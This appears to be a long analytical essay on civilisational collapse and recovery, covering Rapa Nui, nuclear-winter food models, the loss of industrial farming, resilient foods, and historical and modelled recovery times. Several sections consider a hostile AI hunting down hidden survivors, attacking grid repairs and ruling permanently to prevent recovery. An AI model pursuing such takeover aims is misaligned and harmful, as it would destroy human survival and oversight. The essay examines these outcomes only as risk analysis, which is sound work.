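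### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the standard example of an isolated society that destroyed itself. In the usual story, the islanders cut down their palm trees, could no longer build boats or feed everyone, and their society collapsed.

*Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (Bologna and Flores, 2010) uses equations to describe how the island's population and trees affect each other. In the model, the number of people the island can support depends on the number of trees, and each person uses up trees at a fixed rate. If people fell trees much faster than they grow back, the population can exceed what the island can support and then shrink, possibly below the minimum it needs to survive.

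The model does not provide evidence that this happened. Bologna and Flores took the peak of about 10,000 people and the later figure of about 3,000 from earlier accounts, and assumed that the islanders had no outside contact and never changed how they used the trees. Their check against the Maya city of Copán is weak. They predicted a collapse lasting 60–180 years, against a historical estimate of about 100, but they got that range by multiplying their assumed 100–300 years for Rapa Nui by 3,000/5,000, the ratio of the two final populations. A range that wide would probably include the historical estimate anyway.

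Ancient DNA has since provided strong evidence against the story. In 2024, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. Although the islanders had lost their forest, the analysis ruled out a severe population crash in the 1600s, when the collapse is usually supposed to have happened. It also showed that the islanders had some Native American ancestry, probably acquired between 1250 and 1430, so the island was not completely isolated.

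Losing knowledge may have been a more realistic danger for them. Lipo, DiNapoli and colleagues (2021), in *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations*, point out that small, isolated populations can lose knowledge by chance, including knowledge of past conditions that they may need again. They simulated how the pattern of contacts within such a population affects what it retains, and suggest this effect could explain Rapa Nui's distinct local communities.

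Tasmania, Greenland and Rapa Nui are famous because something dramatic happened there, or seemed to. They are therefore not a fair sample of isolated groups, and we cannot use them to estimate what share of such groups die out. It would be much more useful to list every island that people settled, with its size, its distance from its neighbours and what happened to its settlers. But most of those settlers would have arrived with the skills they needed, which many survivors of a collapse would lack.

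### What contact costs

The same islands also provide some of the worst examples of contact. In the early 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders carried off more than a thousand people from Rapa Nui. The few who returned brought smallpox, and by 1877 only about 110 islanders were left. In Tasmania, violence and introduced disease killed most of the Aboriginal population within about three decades of British settlement in 1803. In both cases the outsiders came from a far more powerful society, so one group of survivors would probably do less harm to another. But disease can also spread between equally powerful groups, and a group that has been isolated for generations may have little immunity.

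Contact also exposes groups to the same shocks. Suppose that each isolated group has an 80% chance of dying out, and that contact cuts this to 50% but adds a 5% chance of an epidemic or war that kills everyone in the network. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all of 10 groups die out | Chance that all of 50 groups die out |
|---|---|---|---|
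| Isolated | 80% | 11% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| In contact | 53% | 5% | 5% |

With ten groups, contact is better for everyone. With fifty, each group is still better off in contact, but humanity is much safer if they stay apart. People deciding for themselves would presumably choose contact, so humanity's survival might depend on a few groups that could not reach the others or refused to.

Some benefits of contact require much less of it than others. One marriage between groups every few years provides enough genetic exchange, and a teacher might need to visit only once a decade, but trade and disaster relief need regular visits. Groups could therefore get much of the benefit from rare meetings, and could stop most fast-moving infections by quarantining newcomers for a few weeks.

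### If an AI is watching

None of these studies covers an enemy that searches for survivors, so what follows is inference. A hostile AI could detect radio signals and fires, and it could also follow travellers from one group to the next. The 5% chance of losing the whole network could then become the largest figure in the table above.

If each journey between two hidden groups carried a 1% chance of discovery, one journey per generation would give the AI a 33% chance of finding them over a thousand years. One journey a year would give it a 63% chance within a century. At those odds, the groups could tolerate the risk of travelling for marriage but not for regular trade. They could lower the risk by listening to radio without transmitting, or by agreeing on meeting places in advance, though survivors who had never met could not make such an agreement.

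Complete isolation would also be dangerous, since a hidden group could not call for help after a failed harvest or learn that the AI had stopped working. A group of at least a few hundred people could go without outside marriages for a century or more with little genetic harm, but it could die out within a year if it lacked a doctor, spare seed or somebody who knew the local plants.

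## Food after a loss of sunlight or industry

Seed and local knowledge help a group only if crops can grow. Smoke or dust high in the atmosphere could block sunlight, making it too cold for crops even on the best-run farms. Alternatively, farmers could have normal sunlight but lose electricity, fuel, fertiliser and transport. Most of the research on these two failures concerns nuclear war, solar storms and cyberattacks. An AI could perhaps cause either, though RAND's team found no plausible way for it to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

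### From soot to calories

If the heat of a burning city carries soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, the soot can spread round the world and block sunlight for years. Scientists call the result nuclear winter.

The best-known estimates of the famine come from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, which Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, summarise and update. Xia's team worked in four steps:

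1. A climate model starts with 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere and calculates the change in sunlight, temperature and rain. In the worst case, the air over farmland cools by up to 14.8°C. In the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than now.
2. A crop model simulates maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in that weather. The team assumed that all other crops would do as badly as the average of these four.
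3. A fishery model estimates the catch at sea, and the loss of feed and pasture determines how much meat and milk is left. Wild sea fish supply only 0.5% of the world's calories, so they cannot replace the lost crops.
4. Countries stop trading food, and people eat all the stores in the first year. In the second year, each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kcal a day, and everyone else gets nothing.

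| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 | India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | The US, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

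These results are the source of the widely quoted estimates of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The study used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. Robock, Xia and Mian now estimate, on similar assumptions, that famine after the largest war would kill about 6 billion people.

The cold does the most damage in the north, whoever fights the war. If the war produces 37 million tonnes of soot and farmers keep livestock as usual, the food available in China falls by 78%, but in India, one of the two countries at war, it falls by only 9%. The model leaves out the damage to India's own cities, roads and farms. After the largest war, the United States and China lose about 99% of their food, and most countries have less food per person than a body uses at rest. Speakers at the workshop described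 in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reported that some models show near-total failure of staple crops in the Nordic countries. Ports there could also freeze, so one suggestion was to invest in icebreakers.

Australia is the main country that still feeds itself, and New Zealand also does better than most. Once trade stops, wheat supplies almost half of Australia's calories, and in the model, spring wheat grows there nearly as well as before, or better. Australia's result therefore depends heavily on one crop in one model. Xia's team also expected refugees from Asia and elsewhere to arrive in both countries.

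In the smaller wars, the assumption about trade matters nearly as much as the weather. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if the whole world shared it equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to animals, but nobody expects such sharing. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review written for a United Nations panel with help from ALLFED, warns that even smaller wars would severely disrupt trade. Modelling by Jehn and colleagues suggests that most countries would lose at least half of their food imports in a war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot, because it would hit the main exporters hardest.

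Xia's team left out fallout, stronger ultraviolet light and the loss of fertiliser and fuel, all of which would make the famine worse. They also left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need no sunlight, which would make it milder. Robock and colleagues say current models probably underestimate the harm, but this is true only if people adapt slowly or badly.

A newer crop model gives similar losses. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated maize production, including ultraviolet damage, and let farmers switch to faster-maturing varieties as the weather cooled. ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply* reports that production across 38,572 locations fell by 7% in the smallest war and 80% in the largest. The article's soot figures of 5.5 and 165 million differ from Xia's only because they are in American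 tons. Jehn points out that many studies in this field start from the same climate simulations, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The dispute over soot

Every number in the table depends on how much soot rises high enough to stay up. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues modelled the fires to estimate that amount instead of assuming it. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They simulated the smallest war in the table, with 100 bombs of about the size dropped on Hiroshima. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could wash it out. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

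When the Los Alamos team instead simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at 9–13 kilometres, they got much the same climate as earlier studies. The dispute is therefore mostly about how cities burn, rather than how soot at that height affects the climate.

Xia's co-author Alan Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and that it stopped too soon. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues tested a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the length of the run. They agreed that heat from condensation needed more research. They conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive a strong column of air upwards, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian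 and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

The weakest part of the Los Alamos case seems to be its omission of the heat released when water vapour condenses in clouds. Later simulations by Tarshish and Romps found that moist plumes rise much higher than dry ones, and that air at about 50% relative humidity may be moist enough for plumes to carry soot into the stratosphere. But this supports Robock's side only if firestorms form, and it does not address the argument about concrete.

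Both sides cite the smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, which reached the stratosphere and lasted for months. It contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario. The fires show that sunlight can lift smoke in this way, but they provide very little evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

Other models make it less certain how long the cold would last. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in previous simulations. That difference could determine whether people living on stored food survived. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), a Canadian model produced long-term cooling from 12–24 million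 tonnes of soot, but also a brief warming in the first northern summer. Robock, who reviewed the paper, doubted that the model moved soot realistically, and a second reviewer thought that three runs per scenario were too few to support some of the conclusions. Xia's team had run all but the smallest of their war scenarios only once, though a drop of 14°C is easier to distinguish from ordinary weather than a small warming.

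The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the most thorough recent assessment, did not settle the dispute. Its committee reviewed existing research but did no modelling, and found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. The committee also thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as Xia's. The 150-million-tonne case therefore better represents a very bad war than a typical one.

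*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible nuclear threat affects their judgement. That is a good reason to check their work, but Jehn says this is difficult because the laboratories' data and code are not easily available. Jehn adds that Robock's group has been criticised for overly pessimistic assumptions. Estimates of how well modern cities burn still vary so widely that nuclear winter would be impossible under some and certain under others. The United Nations panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

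### When power, fuel and fertiliser stop

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. Yields fall by 35–48% once farmers have used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75%. Most African countries lose less, presumably because their farmers already depend less on these supplies.

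*Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), an earlier version of the work, put the yield loss at 10–30% in the first year and 34–43% later. It used a statistical model of how yields vary with growing conditions and farm supplies. Such a model may be too optimistic about the first few seasons, because farmers who have never had tractors already own hand tools or oxen and know how to use them, while a farmer in Iowa would have to acquire the equipment and learn to use it.

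A loss of 35–48% is similar to the crop loss in the 47-million-tonne war, after which the world could in principle still feed everyone if it stopped raising livestock and wasting food. But that requires moving grain from the countryside to the cities, and in this disaster the trucks and ships have no fuel, so people in cities could starve while grain rots a few hundred kilometres away. In Jehn's trade model, most countries lose 25–50% of their food imports after an infrastructure failure, which is less than after the nuclear war. That figure reflects only the smaller harvests, so the real disruption could be far worse.

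A nuclear war could reduce sunlight and disable industry at the same time. If reduced sunlight cut crop production to 10% of normal, and the loss of industrial supplies cut the remainder by 35–48%, production would fall to 5–6.5% of normal. This estimate probably overstates the damage, because losing fertiliser does no further harm where it is already too cold for crops to grow.

None of these studies names AI as the cause. Moersdorf and colleagues list solar storms, nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere, pandemics and cyberattacks. An AI could carry out a cyberattack or help to make a pandemic, and the effect on crops would be much the same, but repairs would differ. After a solar storm, engineers could start replacing transformers, and farmers might get some fertiliser back within a few years. A self-sufficient AI could attack anyone who tried to repair the grid, though an AI that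 still depended on the grid would have a strong reason not to damage it.

### Resilient foods

ALLFED and others study "resilient foods", which people could produce after a disaster that ruined ordinary farming. These foods include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops moved to places that have become too cool for their usual crops, and single-cell protein (edible microbes grown in tanks on methane or hydrogen). Jehn cites Rivers and colleagues (2024), who modelled these foods together with continued trade and concluded that rapid adaptation might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths.

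By Xia's figures, if half of the animal feed went to people after the largest war, equal shares would come to about 650 kcal per person a day. Raising this to 2,100 kcal for 6.7 billion people would take the equivalent of about a billion tonnes of grain a year. Jehn puts the world's food stores at about three-quarters of a year's supply, and the cold would be worst two to three years after the war. New foods would therefore have to reach an enormous scale within about a year, or governments would have to ration the stores very strictly while production grew.

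The foods differ in how much they rely on a working economy. Most of this research assumes that industry still functions somewhere, so the last column below is an inference from what each food requires.

| Food | What it needs | If industry has also stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Relocated crops | Suitable seed, moved in time for planting | Possible where the seed is already nearby |
| Seaweed | Coastal sites, boats, ropes and a way to dry it | Possible on a small scale by the coast |
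| Greenhouse crops | Plastic sheeting or glass | Limited to materials people can salvage |
| Single-cell protein | Bioreactors, gas or hydrogen, steady power | Practically impossible |

Jehn argues that humanity could physically grow enough food in a nuclear winter with present technology, and that the bottleneck is likely to be cooperation. That may be right, but most of the evidence so far comes from models, and researchers have not calibrated crop models for such dim light. Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have not finished their trials of plants grown under simulated conditions, and Jehn calls for field trials next. Much of the research also comes from ALLFED, which exists to promote this kind of preparation, and outsiders have had less reason to look for what would go wrong.

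Xia's team thought it would be hard to make all the changes in time to help in the second year. Farmers would also have to adopt them, and an outside expert quoted on Moersdorf's study in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* noted that farm households respond to economic incentives, not commands. Jehn accepts that there is almost no research on how to keep trade going. In the rice crisis of 2007–08, a far smaller shock, export bans spread from country to country. Even if the new foods worked, poor countries might go hungry unless richer ones kept trading and sent aid.

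### What a thousand people need

A small group does not need any of this, provided that it has sunlight. Someone who eats 2,100 kcal a day needs 766,500 kcal a year. Grain contains about 3,500 kcal per kilogram, so a year's food is about 220 kilograms. Suppose that a hectare without fertiliser yields one tonne, and that a quarter of it goes on seed and losses. Then

750 kg ÷ 220 kg ≈ 3.4 people per hectare

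and 1,000 people need roughly 290 hectares, a square about 1.7 kilometres on each side. The table repeats the calculation for other yields.

| Yield per hectare | People fed per hectare | Land for 1,000 people | Land for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes | 1.7 | 580 hectares | 4.7 billion hectares |
| 1 tonne | 3.4 | 290 hectares | 2.3 billion hectares |
| 2 tonnes | 6.8 | 150 hectares | 1.2 billion hectares |

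At one tonne per hectare, the world's roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland could not feed everybody, even if farmers grew only grain. That yield is a cautious assumption, because cereals now average about four tonnes per hectare worldwide and would still average more than two after the losses Moersdorf estimates. It might be optimistic, though, for beginners with poor seed and hand tools.

The 290 hectares are a minimum for other reasons too. If half the land had to lie fallow each year to recover its fertility, the group would need 580 hectares. People cannot stay healthy on grain alone, so they would also need beans, vegetables or animals. One failed harvest would kill them unless they had a reserve, and a year's reserve for 1,000 people is 220 tonnes. If 600 of the 1,000 could work in the fields, each would have about half a hectare to dig, weed and harvest by hand.

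In a nuclear winter, crop yields in Canada or Russia might be zero for several years, so extra land would not help a group there. Each person would need 1.1 tonnes of stored grain to survive five years without a harvest. There would not be enough for billions of people, but a few thousand survivors might well find that much in stocks left by the dead.

### Feeding billions and feeding enough

By Xia's figures, about 1.4 billion people would still have food after the largest war. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, the food supply would have to be more than 270,000 times smaller than the model suggests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) nonetheless describes a book by Robock and Brian Toon that draws parallels between nuclear war and the end of the dinosaurs.

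The estimate of 1.4 billion assumes that a country with a quarter of the food it needs would feed a quarter of its people and let the rest starve. If it gave everyone an equal share, everyone would starve. Countries would probably do something in between, with considerable violence, and the number of survivors could be much smaller. Even so, hunger and violence seem unlikely to kill everyone in Australia, New Zealand and the parts of the tropics where food still grows.

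Resilient foods could therefore save billions of lives while changing the chance of extinction much less. They would matter more to human survival if the darkness were permanent. Soot from a war clears within a decade or so, but the solar collectors in Yudkowsky and Soares's story would block sunlight permanently. Stored grain would eventually run out, and survivors would need food that can be made without sunlight. Single-cell protein is one such food, but making it requires a steady supply of power and gas, which would be hard to hide from the AI. If the Sun still shone, 290 hectares of open fields would also be hard to hide.

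## Rebuilding: models and historical arguments about recovery

A group that can feed itself may last for thousands of years without ever building another power station. Most writers on the subject expect survivors to farm again but are less sure that they would rebuild industry. Nearly all assume that nobody is trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

### Where a catastrophe can lead

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort the long-run future into four classes. Civilisation could carry on much as it is now, suffer a catastrophe, change fundamentally through new technology, or spread into space. They doubt the first could last, if only because the ageing Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They count any civilisation descended from today's as "human civilisation", even one led by machines that people built.

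A catastrophe may kill everyone, leave survivors with farming but no industry, or leave them with neither. The survivors may then stay where they are, recover, or suffer another disaster. Baum and colleagues drew the odds of recovery by hand, without numbers, to stress how tentative their estimates are. They see a substantial chance that people would never lose agriculture, and only a small chance that they would lose it for good. They think survivors would probably lose industry, and would then be about as likely to regain it as not.

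### Farming again

People began farming independently in several parts of the world, so farming does not seem to depend on one lucky inventor. Survivors would also know that farming works and would have far better crops than the first farmers had. Some modern crops, bred to go with a particular herbicide, may yield little without it, but people could still find older varieties and ordinary grain in every major region. Baum and colleagues add that grain is easy to store, move and tax, which helps states to form.

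The climate is the main reason to doubt that survivors could return to farming. People with much the same mental abilities as ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but farming appeared only in the last 10,000 or so, in an unusually stable warm period. It arose in only one of the three warm periods in those 300,000 years, so Baum and colleagues roughly estimate that one in three would suit agriculture. Farming was invented separately several times, but always in that same warm period, so these inventions are weak evidence about whether people could have farmed in a different one.

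The one-in-three figure is probably too pessimistic for survivors, because it describes people who had to discover farming. A group that had seed and remembered how to farm would need only a climate in which crops grow. Past emissions may delay the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years, but they also make the world hotter than it was when farming began.

*On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill's view that even severe climate change would hardly cause a collapse directly, since richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would come through fairly well. The point about adaptation is less reassuring after a collapse, when no country would be rich.

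### What earlier collapses can tell us

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez points out that the eastern half of the Roman Empire survived the fall of the western half, and that other societies thrived in the aftermath. She was also struck by how fast Hiroshima recovered. The bomb burned or flattened about 90% of the buildings, yet trains were running again by about the second day and the water pumps within a few days. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse there would be no undamaged neighbour to provide it.

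Past collapses may also have been milder than they sound. Grist quotes the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp as saying that to a peasant in Spain, the fall of Rome "may have barely been perceptible". In *Goliath's Curse*, however, Kemp expects a modern collapse to be long-lasting and worse than any before it. His British publisher, Penguin, sums up the forecast as "global, swift and irreversible", because today's systems are so fast and closely connected. Unlike the Spanish peasant, who could grow food without Rome, most people today depend on distant farms, factories and power stations.

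Rodriguez answers that connections stop spreading damage once they have broken and the survivors live in separate groups. This is a good argument that a collapse would stop short of extinction. It is a weaker argument that the survivors would recover, so the claim that a collapse would be irreversible depends mostly on whether they could rebuild industry.

### Industry, fuel and metal

Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread from there. Historians still disagree about why it began there. Baum and colleagues cite one explanation based on expensive labour alongside cheap energy and capital, and another based on the scientific revolution and Britain's institutions. China, India, Greece and Rome all had learned societies and large trading networks but did not develop industry. If industrialisation required a rare combination of conditions, survivors might wait a very long time for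 it to happen again.

A single case is weak evidence either way. Industry spread so fast that no other region had much time to invent it independently, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Survivors would also have the ruins of an industrial world around them, so they would at least know that engines and electricity were possible.

Knowing that something is possible does not always lead people to make it. Roman concrete stood in plain view for centuries, but Rodriguez says nobody made modern use of it until about 1800. She found more cases of the opposite, such as societies that got guns without instructions and soon worked out how to improve them. She found only one clear case where people wanted a technology and had a good idea how it worked but could not copy it, which involved Cold War missile designs.

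Fuel is a more serious obstacle, because people have already extracted the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. MacAskill (2022) is optimistic about recovery except in a world that has used up its fossil fuels. He says the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knows of, a 2015 essay by Lewis Dartnell, concludes that industrialising again without those fuels would be difficult.

Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for at least one more attempt at industrialisation. She recalls a mine, probably in Montana, with more coal near the surface than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. Survivors could also make charcoal, as Brazil does on a large scale, or use wind and water power. But they could not use a dam to power a distant foundry until they could make wire and generators.

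Wiblin suggested that a small population might industrialise on coal, find solar panels and nuclear reactors too complicated to make, and keep burning coal until climate change ruined its farms. Rodriguez agreed that this was among the most plausible routes to stagnation or to a cycle of collapses.

Metal should be easier to get, because much of it is already refined and lies in cities and landfills. Baum and colleagues warn that even medieval European forges could not melt iron, but a blacksmith can make a plough from a steel beam by heating it only until it softens. Phosphorus is harder to recover because it disperses when farmers spread it over fields. Rodriguez expects farming to continue without it, but with lower harvests.

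On balance, Baum and colleagues expect each successive civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, though they have little confidence in this.

### How long it might take

Jehn (2024) estimates the time needed to go from hunting and gathering to modern industry by adding up three stages.

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 500–2,000 years | How long prehistoric populations took to recover from declines, and how long farming took to become established in the Near East |
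| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years | 23 regional histories in a large historical database |
| Pre-industrial society to modern industry | About 500 years | The falling share of workers in agriculture since about 1500 |

The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming good conditions and success at each stage. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely, because societies in China, Europe and the Americas reached that level separately, but is quite uncertain whether survivors would get any further.

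The evidence for the first stage, the move from hunting to farming, is the weakest. A population can shrink and grow back without making that move, so the speed of its recovery is a poor guide to how long the move takes. Survivors who kept farming would skip this stage and save up to 2,000 years.

Jehn's figures mostly describe societies that had no example to follow. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have books and broken machines, so their pace should fall somewhere between China's and that of the first industrial countries. This is roughly the reasoning behind Rodriguez's guess of a couple of thousand years at most.

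A small population alone would not hold survivors back for long. If 800,000 people survived and grew by 1% a year, roughly the rate Rodriguez uses for farming societies, they would take about 700 years to reach 800 million, roughly the world's population in 1750. At 0.1%, her figure for hunter-gatherers, it would take about 6,900 years. So a group that failed to restore farming would be delayed first by relearning it and then by waiting for enough people to support specialists.

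### A model of repeated collapse

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate civilisations that collapse and recover over 1,000 years. They mainly want to know whether astronomers could detect civilisations elsewhere, but they also apply the results to Earth.

Each year that a civilisation is active, its technology grows and its resources shrink, each by a fixed amount. It collapses when the resources run out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and stays inactive for a set number of years, the recovery delay. After the delay, its resources return to a set share of their original level, the recovery fraction. The duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation is active.

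One of the ten scenarios, "Living with the Land", has no random disasters, so it can be worked out by hand. The civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year. It keeps a fifth of its technology in a collapse. The recovery delay is 100 years and the recovery fraction is 0.10. Technology starts at 1 and grows by 0.006 in each active year.

| Years | State | Resources | Technology |
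|---|---|---|---|
| 0–240 | Active | Fall from 600 to 0 | Rises from 1 to 2.44, then drops to 0.49 |
| 240–340 | Inactive | None until 60 return at the end | Stays at 0.49 |
| 340–364 | Active | Fall from 60 to 0 | Rises to 0.63, then drops to 0.13 |
| 364–464 | Inactive | None until 60 return at the end | Stays at 0.13 |
| 464–488 | Active | Fall from 60 to 0 | Rises to 0.27, then drops to 0.05 |

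The pattern of 100 inactive years and 24 active ones then repeats. In total, the civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, a duty cycle of 38%. This duty cycle matches the average over 200 simulated runs and is the lowest of the ten scenarios.

The duty cycle does not distinguish a society of farmers with a few old tools from one with a space programme, because any year in which some resources remain counts in full. This includes the later active periods, when technology never rises above about a fifth of its starting level.

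Blanco and colleagues find that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use generally affect the results most. In this scenario, raising the recovery fraction from 0.10 to 0.80 lifts the duty cycle to 70% and cuts the number of collapses from seven to three. Shortening the delay from 100 years to 5 lifts the duty cycle further, to about 87%, but the civilisation then collapses 27 times, so the duty cycle doesn't show which future is better.

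Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates from an earlier set of future scenarios and derived the other inputs from the stories that accompany them. They state that the values for collapse and recovery are not based on observation. Some inputs look odd. "Living with the Land" is supposed to be a low-impact society, but it uses up resources faster than any other scenario. The two scenarios that never collapse have no resource depletion and no risk of disaster, so they could not have collapsed.

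Most importantly, the model's rules make recovery follow every collapse after a set delay. The model can show how a delay and a loss of resources combine, but it gives no evidence that a real civilisation would recover. It treats AI misalignment as one possible source of random disasters, so a civilisation struck by it starts rebuilding after the set delay, as it would after any other disaster. To represent an AI that stayed in power, the model would need an infinite recovery delay.

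### Manuals, seeds and archives

Some preparations could still shorten a real recovery. Dartnell's *The Knowledge* explains what people would need to know to rebuild industry, from farming and medicine to materials and power generation. In the interview, Rodriguez describes one sequence from the book: people build a simple kiln, fire better bricks in it, and use those bricks to build a hotter kiln that can help them make cast iron. Such instructions matter because each step needs only the tools from the step before.

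But books help only if they last and survivors can read them. Rodriguez thinks books could become unreadable within years in a humid climate but might last for centuries in a very dry one. She estimates that there are about 120,000 libraries and expects at least dozens to survive a nuclear war in good enough condition. Over longer periods, people would have to copy the books. Ancient Indian texts that nobody copied have mostly rotted away, and hand copying introduced changes each time. A working printing press would therefore be one of the most valuable things to restore early.

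The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, holds over a million samples from nearly every country. Seeds need cold, dry storage, and even then someone must eventually grow them to produce fresh replacements. Survivors in Chile or New Zealand would also have to know about the vault and find a ship that could reach it. Rodriguez would like more such stores around the world, including "technology banks" that keep well-preserved machines with books explaining how they work.

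| Preparation | What it needs to remain usable |
|---|---|
| Printed manuals | Dry storage, people who can read the language, and copying over the centuries |
| Seed stores | Cold and dry conditions, regrowing from time to time, and survivors within reach |
| Preserved machines | Protection from rust, and materials to copy them with |
| Digital archives | Electricity and working computers that survivors could not yet replace |

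A language model that runs offline might answer questions that a manual doesn't cover, but like any digital archive, it would be usable only until the last computer able to run it broke down. Survivors would benefit from printing the useful answers before then.

Blanco and colleagues point out that stored knowledge can survive and still be useless if nobody can understand it. Someone can read about how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. They suggest learning from people who design nuclear waste warnings, which must remain understandable for thousands of years. One method is to put the message in the place or object itself, and another is to rely on each generation to teach the next. Teaching could also pass on practical skills, but it fails if one generation stops.

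### If the AI has gone

An AI disaster could end with the AI destroyed, for example if a failed takeover wrecked the data centres and power stations it ran on. Baum and colleagues expect catastrophes of the same severity to have broadly similar long-run effects whatever their cause. That seems right in this case, since the survivors would have the same coal, scrap metal and libraries as after a nuclear war.

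Survivors might eventually build AI again, though probably not soon. Wiblin thinks a laptop in a basement would still be recognisable after hundreds of years, but that people would need a large industrial base before they could make new ones. A rebuilt society would probably have engines and electric light for generations before it could train a dangerous AI.

Survivors could also blame industry for the catastrophe and refuse to rebuild it, as Baum and colleagues note. Wiblin mentions the *Dune* novels, in which people win a war against AI and then ban computers but keep their spaceships. Rodriguez finds it plausible that survivors would turn against the one technology that had harmed them, but very hard to believe that everyone would suppress innovation forever. That would require universal agreement or universal control, neither of which has ever existed.

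Japan is her example of how such restraint ends. It avoided many foreign technologies for a long time, until American warships forced it to open to trade. It then sent people abroad to study machines and bring some home to take apart, and modernised extremely fast. A country that kept a ban on AI could come under the same pressure from a neighbour without one.

It is hard to say whether a rebuilt civilisation would handle AI better. It could have records of what went wrong the first time and many years to prepare. But after a thousand years, people might mistake those records for legend, and the governments that became dominant during the recovery might be more brutal or less able to cooperate than today's. Old nuclear weapons, or instructions for making new ones, could make their conflicts worse long before anyone trained an AI.

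Recovery would be valuable even if they were worse prepared. Suppose that a civilisation which develops advanced AI has a 50% chance of coming through safely, a 20% chance of losing control for good, and a 30% chance of a collapse that destroys the AI as well. (All of these figures are invented.)

| What happens after a collapse | Total chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever recovers | 50% |
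| People always recover and face the same odds again | 29% |
| They always recover, but the chance of losing control doubles to 40% in later attempts, and the chance of safety falls to 30% | 37% |

The calculation treats all permanent losses as equally bad. Baum and colleagues describe an exception, a future in which most people's lives are so bad that they would rather be unconscious. They think an AI in control could cause this, perhaps even one designed to make people happy. Someone who feared that outcome much more than extinction might not want humanity to get a second chance at building AI.

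### If the AI is still in power

Baum and colleagues name that kind of future as the only exception to their rule that the cause of a catastrophe makes little difference to what follows. There seems to be at least one more, because an AI that held power could stop survivors from using whatever they find, which they could do after a war or a plague.

If an AI rules the survivors, Rodriguez's argument about innovation becomes a reason to doubt recovery. She doubts that anyone could suppress innovation permanently, because survivors in scattered places would soon be beyond the reach of any human government. Wiblin adds that nobody could rule resettled continents from Christchurch without modern communications. An AI with satellites and robots could, and so might have the universal control that people have always lacked. When Wiblin asked Rodriguez how she was most likely to be wrong, she mentioned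 disasters whose effects never go away. She was thinking of a permanently altered climate, but a ruling AI would fit that description better.

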